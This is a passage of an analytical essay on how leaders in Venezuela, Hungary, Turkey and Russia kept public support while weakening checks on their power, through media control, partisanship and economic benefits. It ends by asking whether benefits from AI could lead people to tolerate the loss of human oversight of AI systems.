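| Respondents giving Chávez the top rating before the closure | Over 50% | Over 40% |
| Respondents giving him the top rating afterwards | Just over 20% | About 25% |
| Fall in Chávez's share of the vote | About 7 points | About 5 points |

Few RCTV viewers stayed to watch TVES. Where Globovisión was available, it made up for about half of the lost viewing time. Chávez's vote share then fell by about 2 percentage points more in those places than elsewhere.

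The gap in approval opened only in 2007, which suggests that big cities were not simply turning against him anyway. The gap remained when Knight and Tribin compared the cities only with nearby states. Internet use, which could also have spread criticism of the government, grew by similar amounts in both groups.

However, the two votes before the closure were on whether Chávez should be president, while two of the three afterwards, in 2007 and 2009, were on whether to change the constitution in his favour. The 2-point difference therefore reflects both lower opinions of him and objections to giving him new powers, and opposition news could have affected either.

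The gap also shrank over time. Knight and Tribin think voters gradually learned what silence meant. In their model, $b$ is the chance that the government is performing badly, $p$ is the chance that journalists find out nothing, $q$ is the share of bad reports that a censor would block, and $c$ is how likely voters think it is that there is a censor. A voter who hears nothing puts the chance of bad performance at

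$$\frac{[p+(1-p)cq]\,b}{[p+(1-p)cq]\,b+p(1-b)}$$

Suppose the government is equally likely to be performing well or badly, journalists discover the truth 60 percent of the time, and a censor blocks every bad report. Voters who do not suspect censorship still put the chance of bad performance at 50 percent when they hear nothing. But they sometimes hear good news and never hear bad news, so their average estimate is only 35 percent. If they think there is a 50 percent chance of censorship, the average rises to about 45 percent. If they are certain of censorship, the average is 50 percent, which is correct. Censorship therefore misleads voters on average only if they are not certain it is happening.

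A simpler explanation for the shrinking gap is that the share of households with cable rose from 17 percent in 2004 to 40 percent in 2011. Cable carried Globovisión everywhere, so places without its broadcast signal were gaining access to the channel.

Kronick and Marshall (2024), in *Collateral Censorship*, compared a different pair of groups and reached what looks like the opposite result. RCTV soon reappeared on cable, so only households without cable remained without it. They found that Chávez's vote fell by 3 to 4 points among voters who lost the channel, relative to those who kept it. Voters who lost it came to think worse of Chávez but not of the economy or of Venezuelan democracy, and the effect was strongest where RCTV had been most popular. Kronick and Marshall conclude that people were punishing Chávez for taking away their soap operas and game shows.

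The two studies are compatible. Kronick and Marshall also found that the backlash was weaker where viewers couldn't switch to Globovisión, so friendlier news helped Chávez, though not enough to make up for the lost entertainment. A free television channel is a benefit too, and many Venezuelans seem to have reacted to losing it much as Russian pensioners did to losing their bus passes.

Both comparisons miss any effect that reached the whole country at once. Kronick and Marshall used software to classify about 4,000 hours of newscasts. They found that after RCTV closed, its main competitors became friendlier to the government and shifted from crime and domestic policy towards international news. Viewers with and without cable both saw this coverage, so censorship may have helped Chávez more than the comparisons suggest.

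Even so, control of the news can't explain Chávez's biggest victory. When he won 63 percent of the vote in December 2006, RCTV was still on the air, and both it and Globovisión gave the opposition about two-thirds of their election coverage. Two other private channels had already become less critical of him, but voters could still easily find criticism of the government.

### Disliking the other side

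Polarization can mean that people want very different policies, as in Svolik's model, or that they dislike the other political camp as people, beyond any disagreement over policy, which is called affective polarization. The difference matters for whether leaders need to buy consent. In Svolik's model, a pension that the opposition would cancel is part of what divides the two sides, so benefits and polarization work together. But a voter who can't stand the opposition would reject it even if it promised her a bigger pension, so the leader would not have to pay her anything.

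Şaşmaz and colleagues found "elastic support" for a strong presidency in Turkey, which arose without any offer of benefits. Partisanship can also change how people judge their own side's fortunes, and may have done so for MHP voters after their party allied with Erdoğan.

If party loyalty also shapes how people see the economy, the economic views recorded in surveys such as Singer's may be a result of supporting the leader rather than a reason to support him.

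### One economy seen by two parties

Hungary illustrates this problem. In March 2025, Bíró-Nagy, Csontos and colleagues (2025), of the Budapest research institute Policy Solutions, surveyed 1,000 adults in person about Orbán's 15 years in power. By then the Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, had become his main challenger.

In the survey, 61 percent of respondents said the value of wages had fallen since 2010, and only 19 percent said it had risen. But according to official statistics, real wages rose in every year except 2012 and 2023, by an average of 8.4 percent a year between 2016 and 2019 and by 9.2 percent in 2024. Only 10 percent of those surveyed listed rising wages and living standards among the government's three greatest achievements.

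Orbán had real gains to advertise and most of the country's media to advertise them in, yet most people didn't believe the gains had happened. This is a problem for the simplest version of both the media explanation and the idea that growth buys support, because media control hadn't convinced people of the gains, and people can't be grateful for gains they don't think they got. Bíró-Nagy and colleagues suggest that the inflation of 2023 had pushed the better years out of people's minds, and that the average hid how unequally wages had grown.

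Supporters of the two main parties described what might have been two different countries:

| | Fidesz voters | Tisza voters |
|---|---|---|
| Economy has improved since 2010 | 46% | 2% |
| State of democracy has improved | 40% | 2% |
| Expected their household finances to worsen, October 2024 | 24% | 49% |
| Expected them to worsen, March 2025 | 8% | 52% |

Some of this gap may reflect real experience. People know their own finances without watching television. Among Fidesz voters, 45 percent said their household was better off than 15 years earlier, compared with 19 percent of the whole sample. Perhaps people who had done well became Fidesz voters, or the government had directed money to its supporters. Of all respondents, 57 percent thought the government cared only about people who voted for it.

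The change in expectations is harder to explain by experience. In October 2024 only 10 percent of Fidesz voters expected their finances to improve in the coming year. By March 2025, after an intense government publicity campaign promising a "fantastic year", 46 percent did. If family budgets had really begun to look that much better, some Tisza voters should have become more optimistic too, but they became slightly more pessimistic. A few disillusioned Fidesz supporters may have moved to Tisza during those months, which would make the remaining Fidesz voters more optimistic on average, but people changing parties can't account for the rise in optimism among the whole sample, from 6 to 21 percent. The most likely explanation is that the campaign raised expectations, almost entirely among people who already trusted the government.

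Blame for the European Union's freeze on much of Hungary's funding followed the same pattern. Among Fidesz voters, 56 percent held the EU alone responsible, compared with 6 percent of Tisza voters. Still, 38 percent of Fidesz voters put at least part of the blame on their own government, so they weren't simply repeating what it told them.

Views of specific benefits were much less partisan. Respondents could name three policies that the next government should definitely continue. Family support came first with 51 percent, followed by the 13th-month pension with 43 percent and the cap on utility prices with 42 percent. Among Tisza voters the figures were 51, 38 and 42 percent, so many of them wanted to keep benefits Orbán had given them even though they planned to vote against him. This counts against the idea that enjoying a benefit is enough to make someone loyal. It fits Svolik's model,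 though Bíró-Nagy and colleagues didn't ask whether respondents expected to lose these benefits under Tisza.

Benefits and fear seem to have gone together for Fidesz's own voters. Among them, 39 percent named family support as one of the government's greatest successes, 37 percent named its measures against migration and 35 percent named the 13th-month pension. A pensioner could easily have chosen all three, and the survey can't show which kept her loyal.

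The answers about democracy cast more doubt on the claim that these voters accepted weaker checks in return for benefits. Only 13 percent of Fidesz voters thought democracy had got worse, and 3 percent named its decline as one of the three biggest problems of the period. Most therefore can't have knowingly traded it away. Some may have answered this way out of loyalty, but even they were unwilling to call what had happened a loss.

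### How much each explanation can claim

The three explanations depend on one another. State contracts helped pay for pro-government newspapers and television stations, which helped the government take credit for raises and pensions. Party loyalty affected which of the government's claims people believed. The news can also create the fear that keeps voters loyal. According to Social Europe (2026), Orbán's government shifted blame onto Brussels, the financier George Soros, migrants and Ukraine's president in election after election. But even though Fidesz controlled most of the media and built its campaign on the threat of war, the share of Hungarians who perceived that threat fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026, and Orbán lost.

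Because of these connections, nobody can divide a leader's support neatly into percentages for each cause. Suppose a pension increase would win him 4 points with balanced news coverage, friendly coverage would win him 2 points without the increase, and the two together would win him 10. The pension then accounts for 4 points if we count it first and 8 if we count it last. The extra 4 points require both, so a study that varies only one will measure a different effect depending on how much of the other is already there.

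Researchers could measure this by combining designs they have so far used separately. Repeating Szabó and Reiff's study of village grants, but comparing places with and without an independent news source, would show whether grants win more votes where the government controls the news. To isolate the effect of partisanship, researchers could survey the same Hungarians before and after the change of government in 2026. If Fidesz voters became pessimistic about the economy within weeks and Tisza voters became optimistic, changes in their incomes would be very unlikely to explain the shift.

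On present evidence, media control has the best-measured effect, which is modest where researchers have isolated it. Access to Globovisión's signal lowered Chávez's vote by about 2 points. Knight and Tribin estimate that closing both opposition channels would have raised his vote by 11 points in the areas that had received Globovisión, but this assumes that every lost minute of news has the same effect. Either effect could decide a close vote like the 2007 referendum, which Chávez lost by about 2 points.

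Partisanship seems to explain better than benefits do why committed supporters stay through bad years and don't object to attacks on the courts, but the evidence for it here is mostly correlational. Benefits have the clearest effect on less committed voters, such as the rural Hungarians who turned out for Fidesz after it announced housing grants. Those voters can decide an election, and a leader who wins can keep removing checks on his power whether or not his voters had them in mind.

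## What happens to support when the economy falters

If benefits buy public acceptance of a leader's growing power, that acceptance should weaken when the benefits shrink. But unhappy citizens can't always remove a leader, and removing him doesn't by itself restore the independence of the courts or the press. Whether support fell, whether the leader lost office and whether checks on his power returned are therefore separate questions. Support fell at some point in Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela and Russia after their good economic years, but only Hungarians voted their leader out.

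### Slow damage and sudden shocks

Leaders who grab power often harm the economy in ways that voters can't easily see. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) studied 51 populist presidents and prime ministers who governed between 1900 and 2020. They compared each country with a weighted mix of similar countries and found that, after 15 years, income per person was about 10 percent lower than it would plausibly have been under other leaders. Not all of these populists dismantled checks on their power, and a country that elects a populist may already be heading for economic trouble, so this is only a rough guide to how much executive aggrandizement lowers incomes.

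A 10 percent loss spread over 15 years means growth of about 2.3 percent a year instead of 3. People still get richer every year and can't see the economy they would otherwise have had, so the loss is much harder to notice than a jump in food prices.

*Democracy in Trouble* suggests that economic trouble removes a leader who is undermining democracy only if institutions are also able to act. In the five democracies it studied that survived such a leader, economic mismanagement and high-level corruption set off protests. The leaders then overestimated their popularity, underestimated the institutions that could stop them, and lost office through elections or impeachment. These conclusions are tentative because they rest on nine cases. The paper compares South Korea and Hungary, which had nearly identical democracy scores when their leaders began to undermine democracy, in 2008 and 2010 respectively.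 South Korea recovered, while Hungary declined so far that by 2018 V-Dem no longer classified it as a democracy. Even so, Hungarians voted Orbán out in 2026.

### Hungary's lean years

After the 2022 election, annual inflation in Hungary peaked at more than 25 percent. According to The Irish Times' *Orbanomics failure costs Hungary’s strongman his grip on power*, prices rose 57 percent from 2020 to the 2026 election, compared with 28 percent in the European Union. The economy barely grew for three years. The EU had also begun to withhold money over corruption and attacks on the courts, and OSW's *Elections in Hungary* puts the frozen total at about €18 billion.

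Kelemen argues that many voters knew about the corruption around Orbán but tolerated it as long as their living standards improved, and stopped tolerating it when living standards fell. If he is right, this is close to the exchange of benefits for acquiescence that the other cases only suggest. By official figures, however, real wages were rising again in 2024, just as the opposition was gaining ground. Still, most Hungarians thought wages had lost value under Orbán, so Kelemen may be right about how people felt.

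With the opposition Tisza party ahead in the polls, Orbán increased spending before the 2026 election. bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's Fiscal Council warns severe austerity needed after election-year spending binge* (2026) reports that Hungary's budget watchdog put the cost of pre-election measures at 0.4 percent of GDP in 2025 and 2.2 percent in 2026. The government planned to give households about 2.3 trillion forints (€5.9 billion) in tax cuts and benefits. It planned to phase in a lifetime income tax exemption for mothers of two or more children. Soldiers and police officers got a bonus worth six months' pay. About 2.3 million pensioners were to get a 14th month's pension, starting with an extra week's payment in February 2026, two months before the vote.

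Fidesz paired the benefits with warnings about the opposition. DW's *Hungary's Orban woos voters with cash incentives and smears* (2025) describes Fidesz's claims that living standards would collapse under Tisza because Hungarians would have to pay for the war in Ukraine, and that Tisza would heavily tax cats and dogs. The political scientist András Bíró-Nagy said that Fidesz wanted undecided voters to think a change of government would cost them a lot, a strategy that Svolik's model predicts.

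Orbán's giveaways may have won him support for a while. By December 2025 Tisza's lead had shrunk from 10 points to 5 in some polls, and observers credited the giveaways. But Tisza won by almost 15 points in April 2026. Either the gain wore off, the polls had exaggerated it, or Orbán would have lost by even more without the spending. Nobody has yet compared people who received the money with similar people who didn't, so we can't tell which.

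### Who left Fidesz

In the election of 12 April 2026, Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, and Fidesz and its small ally won 52. Early reports gave Tisza 138, but Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026) reports that postal and transferred votes raised the official total. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) puts Tisza's share of the list vote at 53.2 percent and Fidesz's at 38.6 percent.

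| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 69.6% | 79.0% |
| Fidesz list votes | 3.06 million | 2.46 million |
| Main challenger's list votes | 1.95 million | 3.39 million |
| Fidesz seats | 135 | 52 |
| Main challenger's seats | 57 | 141 |

Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, argues that Orbán kept his base but was outvoted by a wave of previously passive citizens. In his account, Fidesz's local lists of loyal voters, its patronage and its pressure from mayors still worked, but could deliver only a limited number of votes. He puts Fidesz's 2022 vote at 2.8 million, which matches its constituency total. But that total fell to 2.2 million in 2026. Fidesz's list vote also fell by about 600,000, so on either measure the party lost about a fifth of its votes.

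Fidesz kept most of its base, but its loss of 600,000 list votes was large enough to matter. Nearly 700,000 more people voted in 2026 than in 2022. If Fidesz had kept those 600,000 votes and again finished with 3.06 million, Tisza would still have led unless more than about 330,000 of the missing voters had switched to it rather than stayed home or died. New voters may therefore have been enough to beat Orbán by themselves, but that depends on where his old supporters went, which national totals don't show. OSW notes that turnout rose most in constituencies where observers already expected Tisza to do well, which fits Ésik's account.

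Fidesz lost a similar share of its list voters in 2014 and 2026. In 2014 it still won two-thirds of the seats because the opposition had split, but in 2026 the loss put it out of power. The number of voters who desert a leader can therefore matter less than whether everyone else has agreed on an alternative.

Orbán's own election rules then enlarged the defeat. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, explains that rural constituencies had as few as 30,000 voters and urban ones as many as 90,000, so a party that won the countryside got a far larger share of the seats than of the vote. The system had favored Fidesz while it was winning there.

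### The economy and its rivals as explanations

Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) treats the economy as the main factor, and concludes that even well-entrenched systems can be reversed when they stop providing material benefits. The timing complicates this conclusion. Inflation peaked in the winter of 2022–23, but for more than a year afterwards the strongest opposition party never got above 20 percent in the polls. Hungarians were poorer and angry, but they didn't switch to the opposition parties that existed then.

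That changed in February 2024, when journalists revealed that President Katalin Novák, an ally of Orbán, had pardoned a man convicted in a child abuse case. She resigned, and Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider and ex-husband of the justice minister who had countersigned the pardon, broke with the party and accused it of enriching its friends. That June his new party won nearly 30 percent of the vote in the European Parliament election.

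Later scandals probably mattered less, since pollsters had been recording Tisza's rise for months before they broke. In the last weeks of the 2026 campaign, a former police captain described how the intelligence service had tried to recruit informers inside Tisza, and an army captain said that Orbán's son had promoted a military mission to Chad in which he considered 50 percent casualties acceptable.

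Magyar made it easier for conservatives to leave Fidesz. The earlier opposition had come mainly from the left, whereas he was a patriotic, centre-right politician who kept much of Fidesz's position on migration. He also spent two years touring the countryside, sometimes holding six or eight rallies a day in villages that previous challengers had ignored. When a challenger offers nearly the same policies as the leader, the main difference left between them is the leader's abuses, so even a mild dislike of those abuses can decide a vote.

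The EU's pressure worked partly because freezing funds slowed Hungary's growth and left less money for Orbán's patronage network. It also allowed Magyar to promise to recover the funds, which were worth close to a tenth of Hungary's annual GDP. Voters had reason to think that only a new government could do so, which meant the largest benefit on offer in 2026 depended on voting Fidesz out. In the previous 16 years, Fidesz had been the party providing benefits that its rivals might take away.

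The weak economy seems to be the best explanation for why so many Hungarians wanted a change, and Magyar's arrival seems to best explain why they could agree on an alternative. If the economy had been booming, Orbán might have lost only a president and a minister over the pardon. But this is a judgement about a single election, and it is hard to rule out that the scandal and Magyar's candidacy would have been enough on their own.

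### The bill and the checks

Orbán's government had budgeted for a deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP in 2026. bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian government unveils amendments to 2026 budget* (2026) reports that the new finance ministry expected 8.3 percent without corrective measures and revised the target to 7.5. The ministry attributed 1.3 points of the overshoot to election measures and 0.9 to bad contracts and uncontrolled spending, including a motorway concession, according to Știrile ProTV's *Viktor Orban a lăsat Ungaria cu un deficit real de 8,3%*. The Fiscal Council's estimate for election measures was higher, at 2.2 percent, probably because the ministry counted only spending that the original budget had left out.

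New governments have an interest in making what they inherit look bad, but Komuves and Szakacs report that official statistics also showed the deficit surging to 9 percent of GDP early in the year.

Whoever won the election was going to have to withdraw some of the benefits Orbán had granted. The Fiscal Council had warned beforehand that Hungary would need to improve its budget balance by 1.7 percent of GDP in 2027, which would be hard without spending cuts. HotNews.ro's *Ungaria vrea să adopte euro „cât mai curând posibil” și taie cheltuielile* reports that Magyar's government has since decided to cap the mothers' tax exemption and halt the introduction of the 14th month's pension. It hopes to finish the unpopular cuts well before the 2030 election, much as Orbán waited until after the 2022 election to raise energy prices for heavier users. Magyar's government kept the expensive protection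 against high household energy prices, although the EU had asked Hungary to drop it. A voter who supported Orbán in exchange for the extra pension would have been relying on a benefit that no government could easily afford to keep paying.

By December the European Commission had decided to tighten its deficit procedure against Hungary. Világgazdaság's *Dagad Magyarország költségvetési hiánya, rohanunk a megszorításokba, Kármán Andrásnak egy hete van* (2026) reports that the government had begun rewriting its 2027 budget, and that the first cuts fell on the courts and prosecutors. The EU's rule-of-law concerns had officially ended, so the EU could now release much of the money it had withheld.

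Tisza's two-thirds majority let it amend the constitution alone. With a bare majority, Magyar could have become prime minister and still faced Orbán's appointees in the courts and oversight bodies, with no legal way to change the rules that protected them. His government passed two amendments in its first months, and these are the main changes to checks so far:

| Institution | What Orbán's government did | What changed in 2026 |
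|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court | Took away most of its power over tax and budget laws | Its powers again extend to budget and tax matters, and judges must leave at 70 |
| Ordinary courts | Put loyalists in senior posts | Judges can start the removal of the heads of the supreme court and the national judicial office |
| Prime minister | Set no limit on time in office | Nobody can serve more than eight years in total, which rules out Orbán |
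| Sovereignty Protection Office | Created it to investigate foreign influence, including among its critics | The new government abolished it |
| Fiscal Council | Gave it a veto over the budget | It can now only advise |

Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* lists most of these changes in its report on the larger amendment. Parliament passed the amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz stayed away. It also ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen in 2024. Sulyok signed the amendment five days after the vote.

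The measure in the last row of the table weakens a check on the government. Fidesz appointees could have used the council to obstruct an elected government, but the council could also stop a government from overspending. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objected that the government had allowed only five days for public comment, and that forcing out the president and the head of the Constitutional Court by amendment denied them due process. It compared the new age limit with the lower retirement age that Fidesz used in 2011 to get rid of senior judges. András Baka, who lost his post as head of the Supreme Court after criticizing Orbán's reforms, thinks the approach is justified if it leads to a new constitutional order.

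Both have a point. Orbán had placed loyalists in the bodies that would have judged any attempt to remove them, including the Constitutional Court, which would have conducted the president's impeachment. The ordinary route might therefore have failed. But a government with 71 percent of the seats now chooses the people who are supposed to restrain it. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, says that Magyar has turned Fidesz's own weapons against it, and that it is not yet clear whether this will be good for Hungarian democracy. The government calls the amendment temporary. CMS's *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution* says that the government planned to start drafting a wider reform in autumn 2026, so the lasting checks may be quite different.

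### Turkey: a win with giveaways and a loss without them

Erdoğan caused much of Turkey's inflation by removing the central bank's independence. The new presidential system let him appoint and dismiss the bank's governor by decree, and he dismissed three between 2019 and 2021 as he pressed for lower interest rates. The bank cut rates in late 2021, when prices were already rising quickly, and the lira collapsed. Official inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022.

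Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won Turkey's presidential election in May 2023 despite high inflation, taking 52 percent of the vote in the second round. Before the vote, his government raised the minimum wage by 55 percent, let more than two million people retire early and gave households a month of free gas. A few days before the first round, he announced a 45 percent pay rise for public workers. These measures may have persuaded people that he would protect them from inflation. But he also controlled most television news, and his opponent, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, had never won a national election. The more popular mayor of Istanbul, Ekrem İmamoğlu, faced a possible political ban while he appealed against a conviction for insulting election officials.

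After winning, Erdoğan let the central bank raise interest rates sharply. Pensions fell far behind prices, and the government offered little to make up for it in the local elections of March 2024. The opposition CHP won 38 percent of the vote to the AKP's 35, the first time Erdoğan's party had come second nationwide, and Istanbul re-elected İmamoğlu. Erdoğan had won with giveaways ten months earlier, so his party's loss without them looks like good evidence that the money mattered. But voters also risked less in 2024. A local election couldn't remove the president, so AKP supporters could protest about their pensions without putting the opposition in charge of the country.

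In March 2025 Istanbul University annulled İmamoğlu's degree, which presidential candidates must have, and police arrested him the next day. A court jailed him on corruption charges, which he denies. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and the CHP said some 15 million took part in a vote to make him its candidate. Prosecutors indicted him that November and asked for more than 2,000 years in prison. His mass trial opened in March 2026.

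Erdoğan lost control of town halls because his support fell, but he kept the presidency, and the checks on his power did not return. His term runs until 2028. The constitution bars him from another unless parliament calls an early election or changes the rules.

### Venezuela: a lost majority that changed nothing

After Chávez died in 2013, Nicolás Maduro won the election to succeed him by only 1.5 points. Oil prices halved in the second half of 2014, when years of mismanagement had already damaged the oil industry. By 2021 Venezuela's economy had shrunk by roughly three-quarters, one of the worst collapses anywhere outside war.

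Venezuelans responded as economic voting would predict. In December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly, just enough for the two-thirds majority needed to remove judges and call a convention to rewrite the constitution. But Chávez's allies had first packed the Supreme Court in 2004, and the outgoing Assembly appointed new justices just before it left. The court suspended several of the new legislators, then declared the Assembly in contempt and annulled its laws. In 2016 the authorities also blocked a recall vote against Maduro, a constitutional right that voters had used against Chávez in 2004.

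Venezuelans had let the court lose its independence during a boom, when that independence may have seemed unimportant. They learned how much it mattered 11 years later. Meanwhile, the government relied more on food boxes, arrests and the army, and nearly eight million people left the country, few of whom could vote from abroad.

In July 2024 the electoral council declared Maduro re-elected with about 52 percent, but never published the results by polling station. The opposition collected tally sheets from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, and these gave its candidate, Edmundo González, about two-thirds of the vote. Maduro stayed in office and González went into exile.

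Maduro lost power in January 2026, when American forces seized him in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and his government stayed in place, so his departure did not carry out the voters' decision of 2024 or restore the checks he and Chávez had removed.

### Russia: concessions and new restrictions

The largest protests of Putin's rule up to that time began in December 2011, when the economy was growing by about 4 percent a year, though incomes were rising more slowly than before 2008. Putin had just announced his plan to return to the presidency, and observers and voters reported fraud in the parliamentary election. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Moscow. Many were educated city dwellers whose gains from the boom had not kept them out of politics.

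The protests partly restored one check on Putin's power. In 2012 the government brought back direct elections for governor, which he had ended after the Beslan school siege. But candidates had to collect signatures from local deputies, most of whom belonged to United Russia, so the Kremlin could usually keep anyone it feared off the ballot. Parliament also sharply increased the fines for unauthorized protests.

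In June 2018 the Russian government announced that it would raise the retirement age from 60 to 65 for men and from 55 to 63 for women. Putin's approval fell from about 80 percent to the mid-60s within weeks. He then announced on television that the new age for women would be 60 instead of 63, but his ratings didn't recover for years. That September the ruling party's candidates lost elections for governor in two regions, Khabarovsk and Vladimir, which suggests that the restored elections could still surprise the Kremlin. Police arrested the winner in Khabarovsk, Sergei Furgal, in 2020, and a court later sentenced him to 22 years in prison for ordering murders. He says the case was political.

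In 2020, Putin put forward a package of constitutional changes that let him run for two more terms and guaranteed annual pension increases and a minimum wage no lower than the official cost of living. Voters had to accept or reject the whole package, so it is hard to know which parts they supported. His approval had just fallen to about 60 percent, its lowest in two decades, yet the official "yes" vote was 78 percent. The vote lasted a week with little independent observation, so it is also hard to know how many people supported the changes.

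Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has paid soldiers signing bonuses that can exceed several years' wages in poor regions, along with large sums to the families of the dead. This money has made some poor towns noticeably richer. It is mainly compensation for risking one's life, but it also gives families who depend on it a reason not to criticize the war. Economic growth fell from more than 4 percent in 2024 to about 1 percent in 2025, and the government raised value-added tax from 20 to 22 percent in January 2026. Russians who blame Putin for this have no obvious way to act on it at the polls. His best-known opponent, Alexei Navalny, died in prison in February 2024, and the next presidential election is due in 2030.

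### Why only one of them lost an election

| Country | Support fell | Leader lost office | Checks came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Yes, clearly from 2024 | Yes, by election in 2026 | Partly, with disputed methods |
| Turkey | Yes, most visibly in 2024 | No | No |
| Venezuela | Yes, by 2015 | Only when foreign forces seized him | No |
| Russia | Yes, in 2011 and 2018 | No | Elections for governor only, with vetting |

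The depth of the crisis can't explain these results. Venezuela suffered by far the worst collapse, and Turkey had much higher inflation than Hungary. Yet Orbán lost after a stagnation that was much milder than Venezuela's collapse.

An economic downturn can lead to a leader's defeat only if it comes while votes can still remove him. Orbán had weakened most of Hungary's checks by 2013, long before inflation took off, but he had mainly tilted elections in his favor without deciding who could stand in them. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from the OSCE's election observers, found that the April 2026 election lacked a level playing field, but that candidates could campaign freely and voters had a genuine choice. The number of checks a leader has removed therefore matters less than whether the remaining ones can stop him from excluding a rival or ignoring a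 result.

Magyar and İmamoğlu were both popular challengers to leaders with friendly prosecutors. When Hungarian prosecutors tried to charge Magyar over a minor incident with a phone, the European Parliament, which Orbán couldn't pack, refused to lift the immunity Magyar held as a member. İmamoğlu had no comparable protection, and Turkish courts could jail him before he got on the ballot. Hungary's EU membership also gave Orbán more to lose by seizing further power, though it had not stopped him from seizing a great deal.

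Buying public consent looks more dangerous when voters may not be able to withdraw it later. The benefits only need to last until the leader controls the court that hears election disputes, or the prosecutors who decide which of his opponents to charge. Oil money lasted long enough for Chávez to fill Venezuela's Supreme Court, and Maduro was still using that court after the money was gone.

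## Whether benefits from AI could buy tolerance for lost human oversight

AI could give governments and companies a new source of benefits to hand out, and people could lose human oversight, which is their ability to understand, correct and stop decisions made by or with AI systems. Such oversight overlaps with the checks that Chávez and Orbán removed, because a judge who can't find out how a tax office's AI system reached a decision can't do much to correct it. But oversight can also disappear without anyone attacking it, if officials and managers stop questioning systems that usually work well.

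### Not needed, or paid not to object

Writers on AI often conflate two arguments about what would happen to ordinary people in a rich, automated economy. The withholding argument is that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will need people less and so stop investing in them. The purchase argument is that these governments and companies will pay people well, so people will stop objecting to what they have lost.

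*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the withholding argument to whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because neither can run without human work. American workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. Governments also depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, such as taxpayers, or soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd. If AI systems take over this work, governments will have less reason to care what people want.

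In The Intelligence Curse (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. They argue that the powerful look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by AI revenue would earn nothing by educating future workers, they argue, so it would spend less on schools. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil.

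The two arguments lead to opposite predictions about benefits, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. A government that closes schools because it no longer needs educated workers isn't buying anybody's consent. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome in which people stay well off, through ownership of capital or a basic income, and their prosperity hides how little influence they have left. This is closer to the purchase argument, although Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that anyone would make the payments to keep people quiet.

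Both arguments could hold at different times. Suppose a purely selfish government is deciding how much to spend on each citizen. It gains by spending $b$ a year on her as long as

$$b < R + pV$$

Here $R$ is the revenue the spending brings back through her work, $V$ is what the government would lose per citizen if the public blocked its plans or voted it out, and $p$ is the chance that the public could do either. The table uses invented numbers.

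| Situation | $R$ | $p$ | $V$ | Most it would spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work, and elections are free | 10,000 | 0.5 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| AI brings in most of the revenue, and elections are still free | 0 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| AI brings in most of the revenue, and the public can no longer refuse | 0 | 0.05 | 100,000 | 5,000 |

$V$ rises in the second row because holding office is worth more when the office controls AI revenue. The government then has good reason to be generous even though it no longer needs anyone's work. But if a voter accepts the money and lets oversight go, $p$ falls, and so does the most the government would pay her. This is the commitment problem again, except that she can't even offer her labour as a reason to keep paying. While the government is still generous, she could easily miss this and conclude that the withholding argument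 was wrong.

A government with some goodwill might keep paying anyway, especially if AI had made it so rich that it hardly noticed the cost. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine reply that greed and competition between states have no natural stopping point, and that people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no power. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the payments would stop.

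### What the Gulf states pay their citizens

The withholding argument would be stronger if oil states generally left their citizens poor. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, says they do. It says that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil and that most of their citizens still live in "abject poverty", but it gives no poverty figures.

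The claim is almost certainly wrong for Oman and Saudi Arabia. The Intelligence Curse quotes research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman, where public services expanded quickly from the 1970s. Child mortality there fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. Saudi Arabia has poor citizens and millions of badly paid foreign workers, but its citizens get free public health care and schooling, and the state employs a large share of those with jobs. The claim is much closer to the truth for Venezuela after its economic collapse.

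Eibl and Hertog compare Equatorial Guinea with Oman because both had resource revenue of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, yet only Oman's built clinics, so that lack of need can't fully explain the neglect in Equatorial Guinea.

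Eibl and Hertog think the difference lies in whether a ruler has reason to fear a revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, public-sector jobs and pay, and his government banned demonstrations. This looks like the second row of the table, where there is a great deal to lose and the public might still refuse. The Gulf states' payments therefore fit the purchase argument better than the withholding argument, but they are an imperfect example because these citizens had no free national elections to give up and the police gave them another reason to stay quiet.

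Drago and Laine accept that threats of revolt produced welfare states in most of the Gulf monarchies. They doubt that such threats would protect anyone from a government with advanced AI. A ruler who has bought off a revolt can go back to repression later, and with better surveillance and cheap armed drones he might have no revolt to fear.

### Where the comparison with power grabs holds

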